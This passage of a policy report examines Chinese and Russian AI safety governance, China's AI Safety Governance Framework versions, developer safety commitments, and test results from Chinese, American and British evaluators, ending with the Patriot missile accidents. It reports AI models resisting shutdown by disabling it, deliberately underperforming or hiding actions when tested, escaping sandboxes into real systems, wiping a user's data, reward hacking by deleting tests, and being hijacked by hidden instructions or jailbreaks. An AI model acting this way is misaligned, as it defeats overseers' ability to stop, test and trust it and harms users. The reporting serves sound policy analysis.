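*Red Lines* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours tougher policy towards Chinese AI, treats this loyalty as a threat to the United States and argues that it is deepening with every new model. Such a steady trend is doubtful given the differences CEIAS found between developers. The worry about exports is better founded, because Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, and Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions built into the weights go wherever the model goes. A company in Nairobi that builds on a Chinese model could pass on Chinese censorship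 to its customers without knowing it.

The regime can also exempt itself, because the Interim Measures apply only to services for the public. Ministries and the armed forces may use models without the political filters, and have good reason to if the filters make a model less accurate. Political control would then protect the party from what the public might read without making the systems the state could do the most harm with any safer.

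### Russia starts with the state's own systems

Russia's leaders also want to control political speech, but much of their civilian AI policy stems from a fear of depending on foreign technology. Officials call models that Russians build and run at home "sovereign". A February 2024 presidential decree defined "trusted" AI as technology that meets security standards, follows principles such as objectivity and non-discrimination, and cannot harm people or damage the interests of society and the state, a definition that, taken literally, no AI system would meet.

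The more practical rules concern reliability and liability. Since March 2026, an order from FSTEC, the service that oversees the protection of state information, has barred government bodies from giving restricted data to an AI model's developer. It also requires them to set criteria for detecting unreliable answers. A 2024 law requires companies that test AI under relaxed regulations to insure against harm the AI causes.

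Russian ministries have to check AI models for wrong answers, while Chinese companies mostly have to check for forbidden ones. Russia's approach is closer to alignment in that respect, but it gives officials little practice in examining other people's models before release. That practice is the main thing China has gained from its political controls. Building and hosting a model in Russia makes it harder for a foreign supplier to sabotage or switch off, but the model can still invent facts, leak data or ignore its instructions.

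## How did loss of control become a concern of the Chinese state?

TC260, the committee behind the test that Chinese chatbots take before launch, has warned since September 2024 that AI could escape human control. The warnings appear in a separate series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which TC260 updates every September. A chatbot can pass the pre-launch test without being asked about this danger. The frameworks are good evidence of what worries Chinese officials but poor evidence of what officials will require, because the documents are guidance and a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring them.

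### Three versions in three years

TC260 wrote the first version to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic proposals that Xi Jinping had announced in 2023. That purpose stands in the introduction to the English edition, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The series therefore began partly as foreign policy. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, compares how the first two versions described loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) added a third description:

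| Version | What might go wrong | How TC260 presents it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control | Something nobody can rule out in future |
| 2.0, September 2025 | AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | A future scenario, now with a principle of "preventing loss of control" |
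| 3.0, September 2026 | AI improves itself recursively; models take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and refuse instructions | A trend already visible, with reported cases |

Self-replication matters because an AI that has copied itself to other machines survives when its operators switch off the original. An AI might seek power, in the form of money, computers or access, because these help with almost any task. A sudden leap in intelligence would leave regulators with tests designed for a much weaker system. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build still better ones, could cause such a leap.

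The biggest change is that TC260 wrote in 2024 about an AI that might someday exist, but in version 3.0 it wrote about AI as it is now. In the preface, it wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency to improve itself, and that people should watch whether the technology outruns their ability to foresee and control it. At that point in the text, TC260 calls only for "attention and vigilance", a mild response to such a large danger.

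Guidance can still influence companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called version 2.0 a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark (translated in China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). In the Chinese original, published by state television's news service, he compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A developer that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot has good reason to follow the guidance.

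The CAC also has a bureaucratic reason to continue the series. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the CAC has not rushed to make new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and maintains its influence through TC260's annual updates. An agency that wants to stay in charge of AI policy would want a new document every year even if it were not very worried.

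### What the rest of the state had done by July 2026

In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and has no regulatory power. It gave foreign safety researchers an organization in China to talk to, and its debut at a foreign summit suggests this was a large part of its purpose.

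China's first domestic measures did little to put the concern into practice. TC260's incident guidelines left out loss of control, though they came out in the same month as version 2.0 of the framework, which discussed it. The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is legally binding, unlike the frameworks, but it does not discuss loss of control. AI Safety in China describes the clause as mainly a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers.

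The joint guidelines on agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 are more practical. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should also keep the final say over decisions the agent makes by itself. For example, if a factory's purchasing agent started ordering parts from an unapproved supplier, a monitor would discover the problem and flag the orders. A manager would intervene by correcting the agent's instructions, or block it by cutting off its access to the company's account. Recovery would mean cancelling the orders and restoring the records.

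These duties closely match the second of the six practices, keeping the means to interrupt a system. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which suggests the limited kind of failure that Apollo Research calls deviation. Guidelines also rank below regulations such as the Interim Measures, so a developer has less to fear from not following them. TC260 had already done some of the technical groundwork in a 90-page report on agents. According to AI Safety in China, most of the report concerns everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommends limits on autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms".

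In July 2026 Xi took up the subject himself when he attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI gathering, for the first time. He said that the authorities should pay close attention to AI's risks and that AI should "always remain under human control". Beijing had already used that phrase in the 2023 initiative, but Chinese officials study their leader's speeches for instructions, and a ministry that wants money or staff for AI safety can now quote him. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi repeated the point at the White House on 24 September.

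### Inside version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters, along with unnamed research institutes and companies.

The principle of preventing loss of control has changed in emphasis since 2025. An expert commentary on the CAC's website had linked the original principle to threats to human survival and to AI "breaking loose". In version 3.0, the first danger listed under the principle is agents whose behaviour runs out of control. The principle then calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. Version 3.0 still addresses human survival in another principle,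 which calls for timely action against anything that endangers it.

A new entry describes models whose behaviour "deviates from expectations". To finish a task, such a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security protections. It may also deceive the people evaluating it, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 lists this among the faults of models themselves, beside hallucination (making things up) and weak safety training. It puts full escape from human control in a different category, the "derivative" risks that AI poses to society. The separation is useful because engineers can already look for faults in a model, whereas nobody in particular is responsible for preventing a full escape from human control.

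A box beneath the entry gives three examples:

- Some models that received a shutdown order kept working, by altering or disabling the shutdown program.
- Some that recognised a test performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some that were trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and into real outside systems.

TC260 rightly concludes that these cases threaten both the ability to interrupt a system and the validity of safety tests. A regulator cannot rely on tests to approve models if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Another box, on cyberattacks, describes advanced models repeatedly breaking through the limits of test environments. In the surrounding entry, TC260 warns that an agent given a legitimate task might launch an attack without being told to.

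Agents also have their own risk category and a nine-page annex on managing it, the longest of the three. The category covers stolen identities, excessive permissions, misunderstood goals, tampered tools and corrupted memories. Most of these are familiar security problems. For example, an attacker could steal money by planting a false bank account number in a purchasing agent's memory, even if the agent is not misaligned. But controls on identity and permissions would also limit what a misaligned agent could do.

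The rest of the document makes it hard to read version 3.0 as a call for restraint. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", a phrase the Party has long used for economic development. The same sentence makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal of governance, so the text does not settle which takes precedence when the two conflict. It also promises developers room to make mistakes inside regulatory "sandboxes", where they can try new products under supervision. Under supply-chain risks, it accuses certain countries of using export controls to block the global AI supply chain. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which helps explain why chip controls appear in the same chapter as deceptive models, a pairing an American reader may find odd. From Beijing's point of view, a sudden loss of chips is also a danger to Chinese AI.

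### Did American accidents shape the text?

The third example in the box closely resembles events that American companies had just disclosed. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent in a cybersecurity exercise got around its restrictions and broke into another company's systems. Anthropic also disclosed incidents of its own. TC260's example has the same unusual combination of events, in which a model being tested seeks a better result, escapes from isolation and breaks into a real organisation. TC260 credits "industry reports" without naming a company or country.

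A rival's accident could become a Chinese rule in five steps:

1. The foreign developer publishes an account of what happened.
2. Chinese media report it.
3. Specialists who advise regulators decide that Chinese systems could fail in the same way.
4. TC260 puts the danger into its guidance.
5. Regulators turn the guidance into a technical standard or a binding rule.

There is good evidence for the second step. On 9 August, an official news site ran 中国网's *美国AI频频翻车，智能体自主攻击隐患浮上水面* (2026), whose headline means that American AI keeps failing and the danger of autonomous attacks by agents has surfaced. Twelve days later the Economic Observer, a business newspaper, published 方's *AI 智能体失控风险* (2026), which explicitly discussed the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures as a loss-of-control risk. Anyone drafting version 3.0 could have read about the disclosures weeks before its release.

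The third step is harder to see because the drafters have not explained where their examples came from. Chinese officials do read foreign safety research. ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations, covers a report by authors from the state think tank CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry. The report cites German work on jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) and Stanford's annual AI Index, and lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. After version 3.0 appeared, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said on state television that there were now real cases to investigate of risks that people had mainly explored in hypothetical exercises. His comment, in 央视新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), came too late to have influenced the framework, but it describes how an accident could help someone already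 arguing for precautions.

The incidents cannot explain the concern itself, because it had been in the frameworks since 2024. TC260 would have published a new version in September 2026 anyway, and the May guidelines on agents came before the July disclosures. Wen attributes the new focus on agents to the jump in AI capabilities from late 2025 and does not cite any accident as a cause. Before 2026, foreign researchers had already reported models resisting shutdown and underperforming in tests, so the first two examples in the box need not have come from that summer.

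Chinese experts also had failures closer to home. The Straits Times reports that in August a model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, bypassed a British government testing sandbox. Xu Ke, a Tsinghua professor, told a computing conference about a student who had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data (李, 2026, *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, China Youth Daily).

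TC260 most likely took its third example, and perhaps some of its material on cyberattacks, from the American disclosures. The disclosures may also have helped persuade it to move misbehaving models from the list of future possibilities to the list of present faults. A draft from before July would show how much the text changed.

The fifth step has not happened yet, and the precedent is mixed. TC260's 2024 requirements for chatbots became a national standard, but the standard left out their warning about deceptive or self-copying AI. The first step is also unreliable, because companies decide what to publish and when. State television reported that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health-insurance portal without authorisation in June, and that OpenAI did not notify Australia until 10 September.

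People can also draw a different lesson from news of an accident. The day before TC260 released version 3.0, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A reader of Chen's article might conclude that China needs stronger defences against American AI rather than better control of its own.

### How serious is the concern?

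Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The report came out before the incidents of 2026, so the think tank might rank the risk higher today. Testing has also narrowed in at least one case. ChinAI notes that CAICT's April 2024 safety benchmark covered a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but that the early 2025 update gave results only for hallucination.

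Officials who explained version 3.0 to the public talked mostly about ordinary compliance. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), one from the CAC's data and technology centre called for better ways to detect polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to test the strength of safety guardrails. Another, from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. These measures would help against a misbehaving agent, but officials would want them even if they had no concern about loss of control.

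Beijing's economic plans seem likely to increase China's exposure to the risk. Lee (2026), writing for an American think tank focused on technological competition with China, notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the government wants the use of AI agents and new intelligent devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. If people hand over that many tasks that quickly, they could lose control *to* AI even if every agent obeys. In September 2026, Beijing also rejected American proposals to slow down AI development, and an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

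On the other side, the concern turns up in many parts of the state. The CAC, the science ministry and the foreign ministry have all taken up AI safety in some form, and Xi has spoken publicly about human control. Chinese officials are expected to echo the leader, though, so ten of them quoting Xi's sentence may reflect only one opinion. Slogans are also ambiguous. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) treats a national security essay's call for "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" technology as a hint of concern about loss of control, but the same words could describe technology that no foreign supplier can sabotage. The agent guidelines are better evidence, because several agencies agreed on specific duties two months before Xi's speech.

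Officials have also raised the subject at home, where doing so wins no diplomatic credit. State television told viewers that the July break-in had happened in the United States but raised a question for every country, when it could have presented the incident simply as an American failure. A scholar from Fudan University explained that a similar agent might in theory reach police systems or traffic lights. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, said that the agent had meant no harm and had learned unacceptable methods from human data, which is a fair introduction to the alignment problem for a general audience. The broadcast also suited Beijing's interest in making American AI look dangerous, so it is not proof of sincerity. Version 3.0 comes with a full English translation and is plainly meant for foreign readers too.

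On balance, Chinese officials seem to mean what they write about AI agents that exceed their orders, because such agents can already delete files and spend money. There is much less evidence that they would accept a serious delay to avoid losing control of a far more powerful system.

### Why the Party might fear it for its own reasons

The Communist Party has reason to dislike an AI that acts without permission, whether or not it cares about humanity in general, because the Party's rule depends on knowing who has power and being able to take that power away. At the conference where Xu Ke described his student's accident, one speaker proposed four limits: an AI must not set its own ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, expand its own resources or widen its own permissions. These would work equally well as rules for a provincial official. The Party's discipline inspectors would soon investigate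 an official who chose his own goals, approved his own promotion, enlarged his own budget and extended his own powers.

Responsibility matters to the Party for a similar reason. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the police ministry, told the same conference that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so the people and organisations behind it must. He wants agents to have digital identities that the authorities can check and trace. Such a system would help investigators find the owner of a runaway agent and help police identify anyone using an agent to organise a protest. A security official would probably count both as benefits.

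China's leaders should find the problem of models that deceive evaluators especially familiar. They have long depended on reports from subordinates who want to look good, and some local officials falsify their figures. A model that behaves well only during an inspection creates the same problem, and the inspectors also do not understand how the model works.

The fear of losing control can be strong enough to justify real sacrifices, as when China's leaders stored their nuclear warheads apart from their missiles. They have not yet made a comparable sacrifice to keep control of AI.

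The fear is also political. Lee asks whose control Xi means by "human control", and notes that Chen's account of AI risks begins with political security, including fake videos of leaders that could set off unrest. An agent that faithfully served an ambitious general or a rich businessman would be under human control, but the Party would regard it as a threat. Fear of disobedience gives Beijing a reason to fund stop controls, traceable identities and tests that a model cannot cheat, but no reason to limit what an obedient system may do.

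## Do Chinese developers do what the safety documents ask?

Chinese officials write the safety frameworks, but these are only guidance, and companies decide how to train, test and release their models. On the evidence up to late 2026, China's leading developers are fairly good at stopping a model from writing forbidden text. They are worse at stopping an agent from carrying out a harmful task, and they have published very little about when they would withhold a model.

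### Promises and published policies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The text came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body within the state institute CAICT. AGORA's database entry *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* lists the main promises: safety and risk management teams, rigorous testing, protection of data and infrastructure, more transparency, and safety research.

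The Carnegie Endowment noted that the alliance's wording closely resembles the Seoul Commitments, which developers from several countries made at a summit in South Korea seven months earlier. Both texts include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. The alliance probably borrowed from the Seoul text, and such borrowing is one way a safety measure can spread without a treaty.

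The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set limit. AGORA's list of the Chinese commitments includes no such promise. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories of the Chinese commitments described how they had carried them out, but these were the companies' own accounts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies signed further commitments on agents in February 2026.

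A frontier safety framework is more specific than a pledge because it sets out which dangers a developer will test for, what result would be too dangerous, and what the developer would do then. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from Z.ai, Alibaba's cloud division or DeepSeek. China does have a detailed framework from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is a state-backed research institute, but it does not bind the companies whose models the laboratory tests.

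### What Chinese testers found

The Shanghai framework sets two thresholds for each danger, a "yellow line" and a "red line". A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a limited release, and if a model crosses the red line, its development or deployment should be suspended. These rules put the sixth practice, holding back, in writing. No model crossed a red line in the first round of tests in 2025, so nobody has yet had to decide whether to follow the suspension rule.

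*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported the laboratory's next round of tests, which covered 13 models, eight of them from six Chinese companies but none from DeepSeek. In hacking puzzles, the models solved easy and medium problems but failed when a task needed long planning, and they seldom recovered from a first mistake. The results on deception were more worrying, because a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects if just 1% to 5% of its training data was bad. The laboratory also studied agents that change their own memory and tools as they work, and found that safety reminders in the prompt gave only "superficial protection" against learning bad behavior.

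These researchers have some influence on the state. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group to draft China's AI safety standards and made Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director and one of the report's authors, its chair. Zhou's staff at the laboratory test models for deception and self-replication, and at the group's first meeting he called for anticipating frontier risks.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models over time. It began in 2025 with 15 developers from around the world and four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each danger, the platform scores a model's capability and safety and combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises as the model becomes more capable and falls as its safeguards improve. A model that is highly capable in virology but refuses to answer questions about it can therefore score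 as less risky than a less capable model that answers everything.

Testers learn little about loss of control from refusals, so the platform includes an honesty test. A model that lies under pressure may also misreport what it can do or has done. In the first results, 30% of models scored below 50 out of 100 for honesty, and the highest loss-of-control index had risen by 50% in a year.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Companies' self-interest may explain the difference. A journalist can ask a chatbot for a nerve gas recipe and publish the answer, which embarrasses the company, but few customers will notice if a model hides its abilities from testers.

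By August, the risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices would rise if models became much better at hacking while their safeguards stayed the same, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards got worse. A change of method might also account for some of the increase, since Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July.

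CAICT's tests are closest to the government, and outsiders learn the least from them. In July 2025 it tested how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu write code. It rated one model's risk "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Jeffrey Ding says he had overlooked these tests when he concluded that CAICT's testing had narrowed to hallucination. CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but a hospital choosing a model cannot tell which ones are risky, so a bad result does the developer little harm.

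CAICT's Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its list of risks. The first results that year covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse an unsafe or malicious task. Concordia AI notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and that CAICT had not made clear when it would test the rest.

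### The same grades for both countries

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, judges Chinese and American companies by the same standard. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers, including Zeng Yi of Renmin University, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Overall scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table omits the French developer Mistral, which came last with 0.33.

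| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F |

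The five American companies score 1.78 on average, and the three Chinese companies score 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice that difference, so nationality is a poor predictor of any one company's score. Z.ai and Alibaba also scored higher than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that includes safety benchmark results and privacy protection. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

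The reviewers thought that the better ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership, and called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity". That criticism seems harsh if the question is whether people are safer, because a safeguard works equally well whether a company chose it or the government required it. But it is a fair warning about dangers that regulation doesn't yet cover.

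The grades partly measure how much companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so any good work they did in private received no credit. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, a complaint Chinese companies could also make.

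American companies look worse than Chinese ones on keeping their word. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had pledged to pause on their own if their models came too close to certain dangers. By the summer of 2026, all four had weakened or dropped those pledges. Chinese developers had much less to go back on, since none of the three in the index had published a framework with such a pledge.

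### What American and British testers found

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests foreign models for the US government, published results on agents built with DeepSeek's models. CAISI tested whether an attacker could hijack the agents by hiding an instruction where they would read it. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey such instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, the same model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

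The US government had an interest in that result, which the commerce secretary presented as proof that American AI "dominates". This makes the favourable findings about a Chinese model that CAISI published in July 2026 easier to believe. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. When an automated program kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. The result shows that a Chinese developer can largely fix the fault that looked worst in 2025, but not that DeepSeek has improved, since a different company made this model.

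Resistance to hijacking protects the customer, who will not buy an agent that gives away passwords. GLM-5.2 did less well at protecting everyone else. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on 10 tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

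CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, whereas it tested the American models with their companies' safeguards outside the model, such as separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests. But CAISI's method is realistic for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker would also run it on their own servers and could remove its refusals.

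Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, had similar weaknesses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American institutes, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or break into networks. Kimi K3 was less skilled than its American rivals. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 was the Moonshot model that escaped from a British test environment in August, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

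Lower capability limits the harm that weak safeguards can do. But Kimi K3 is open-weight, and UK AISI warns that once developers release a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor misuse, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Tests of safeguards may also become less reliable. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models do. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

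### What changed from August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and released it in stages, letting people use the model before they could download its weights. The model was nearly as good as American models at finding and exploiting software flaws, and some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Delaying the weights gives maintainers time to fix such flaws before any attacker can download the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs.

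This is the closest any of these Chinese developers has come to holding back, but it is a modest step. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights, not the model, and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the weights once they were released. The company also had a commercial reason to look helpful to defenders. It could point to the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American models' guardrails had blocked the work. Strict refusals can obstruct defenders too, so not every refusal is a gain in safety.

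ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as its main AI research team. Despite the department's name, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a team that finds, generates, cleans and evaluates training data. Clean data matters for safety, as the Shanghai tests of deception suggest, but ByteDance would need it for a competitive model anyway. The department's head used to oversee platform responsibility at TikTok, which is closer to content moderation than to testing whether an AI agent will stop when told to.

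DeepSeek's work is closer to alignment. In October, Concordia AI covered the company's methods to stop agents from reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the job. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Any company that sells coding agents wants to stop this, since customers pay for working software. TC260 also warned in September about models that break rules to raise their scores, so the official guidance matches the company's commercial interest.

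Later in October, Concordia AI reported that Kimi was limiting its help with cyber offence. Three months earlier, the British and American institutes had found that Kimi's safeguards did not prevent such work. The foreign tests may have prompted the change, but other possible causes are the escape in August, Chinese officials' growing worry about cyberattacks, and Moonshot's own customers.

### Why do the gaps remain?

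One explanation is that companies fix what the regulator checks. The CAC's pre-launch test covers what a model writes, and Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* points out that a substantial part of the test is based on the Party's own definition of safety. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance, has said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. The test results fit this explanation closely. CAICT found agents that seldom wrote harmful text but often accepted harmful tasks, and CAISI found much the same in GLM-5.2.

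Chinese companies can also act quickly when a rule is binding. Alibaba took Qwen's agent features offline around the start of July 2026 because of new regulations on human-like AI services, and ByteDance soon announced the same for its chatbot Doubao, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). Neither company has taken a comparable step because of TC260's guidance on loss of control. However, the CAC cannot be the whole explanation, since xAI and Mistral are not under its authority and also failed the July index.

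Lack of resources explains less. Chinese companies are short of chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's answers) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that such constraints and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. A company with too few chips may well use them for training instead of long tests of agents. But writing a safety framework takes people rather than chips, and Alibaba can afford to hire them. Z.ai, whose revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, scored slightly higher than Alibaba and answered the survey that Alibaba ignored.

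Competition best explains the reluctance to hold back, because it affects both countries. Some of the American companies that weakened their pledges cited what competitors might do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. This is the stag hunt again, this time among companies. Anthropic's precautionary slowdown in September 2026 shows that a leader can exercise some caution by itself. A Chinese company that is months behind has less room to slow down, especially if it also has to win customers from several domestic rivals.

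Regulation explains better than competition why a model refuses a harmful question and then performs a harmful task, since either refusal would hurt the developer's business about equally. Regulation can also make delay less damaging, because a rule that takes Qwen's agents offline takes Doubao's offline too, and neither company loses customers to the other. If the CAC required tests for dangerous capabilities before launch, Chinese developers would probably run them. But the CAC cannot impose the same delay on OpenAI, so stricter tests would give Beijing more reason to worry about falling behind the United States.

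## Do armed forces want reliable AI for their own sake?

A Chinese developer loses little when its agent helps a stranger break into a foreign network, but an army is often the first to suffer when its own weapon misbehaves. An unreliable weapon may kill its own side or stop working as soon as the enemy jams it, and one that fires on a foreign ship by mistake can start a fight that nobody ordered. Commanders therefore have a selfish reason to want aligned weapons. It is less certain that they want a person in charge of each decision, because people are slow and an enemy can cut the radio link to them.

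### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry later found a combination of faults. The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew, and it mistook the descending Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and narrower criteria based on what Iraq might fire would have been safer. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, was probably not working. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew lacked information that other units had. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they thought the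 missile was heading towards them.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had falsely reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how commanders had become more cautious after the first accident and kept launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready. The battery's computer was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Nobody had disobeyed and the machine had followed its settings, but its commanders had only wanted it prepared to fire. That makes the accident an alignment failure in a very simple machine.

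In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new displays, software and training. But in 2017 John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot accidents, wrote that crew training still fell short of what such an automated system required.

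### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

The Patriot accidents also had a statistical cause that better software would reduce but not remove. Suppose an AI system examines 10,000 radar tracks. It recognises 99% of enemy missiles and mistakes 1% of friendly aircraft for missiles. How far a crew should trust its alarms depends on how many of the tracks really are missiles:

| | Quiet day | Massed attack |
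|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 10 | 1,000 |
| Friendly aircraft | 9,990 | 9,000 |
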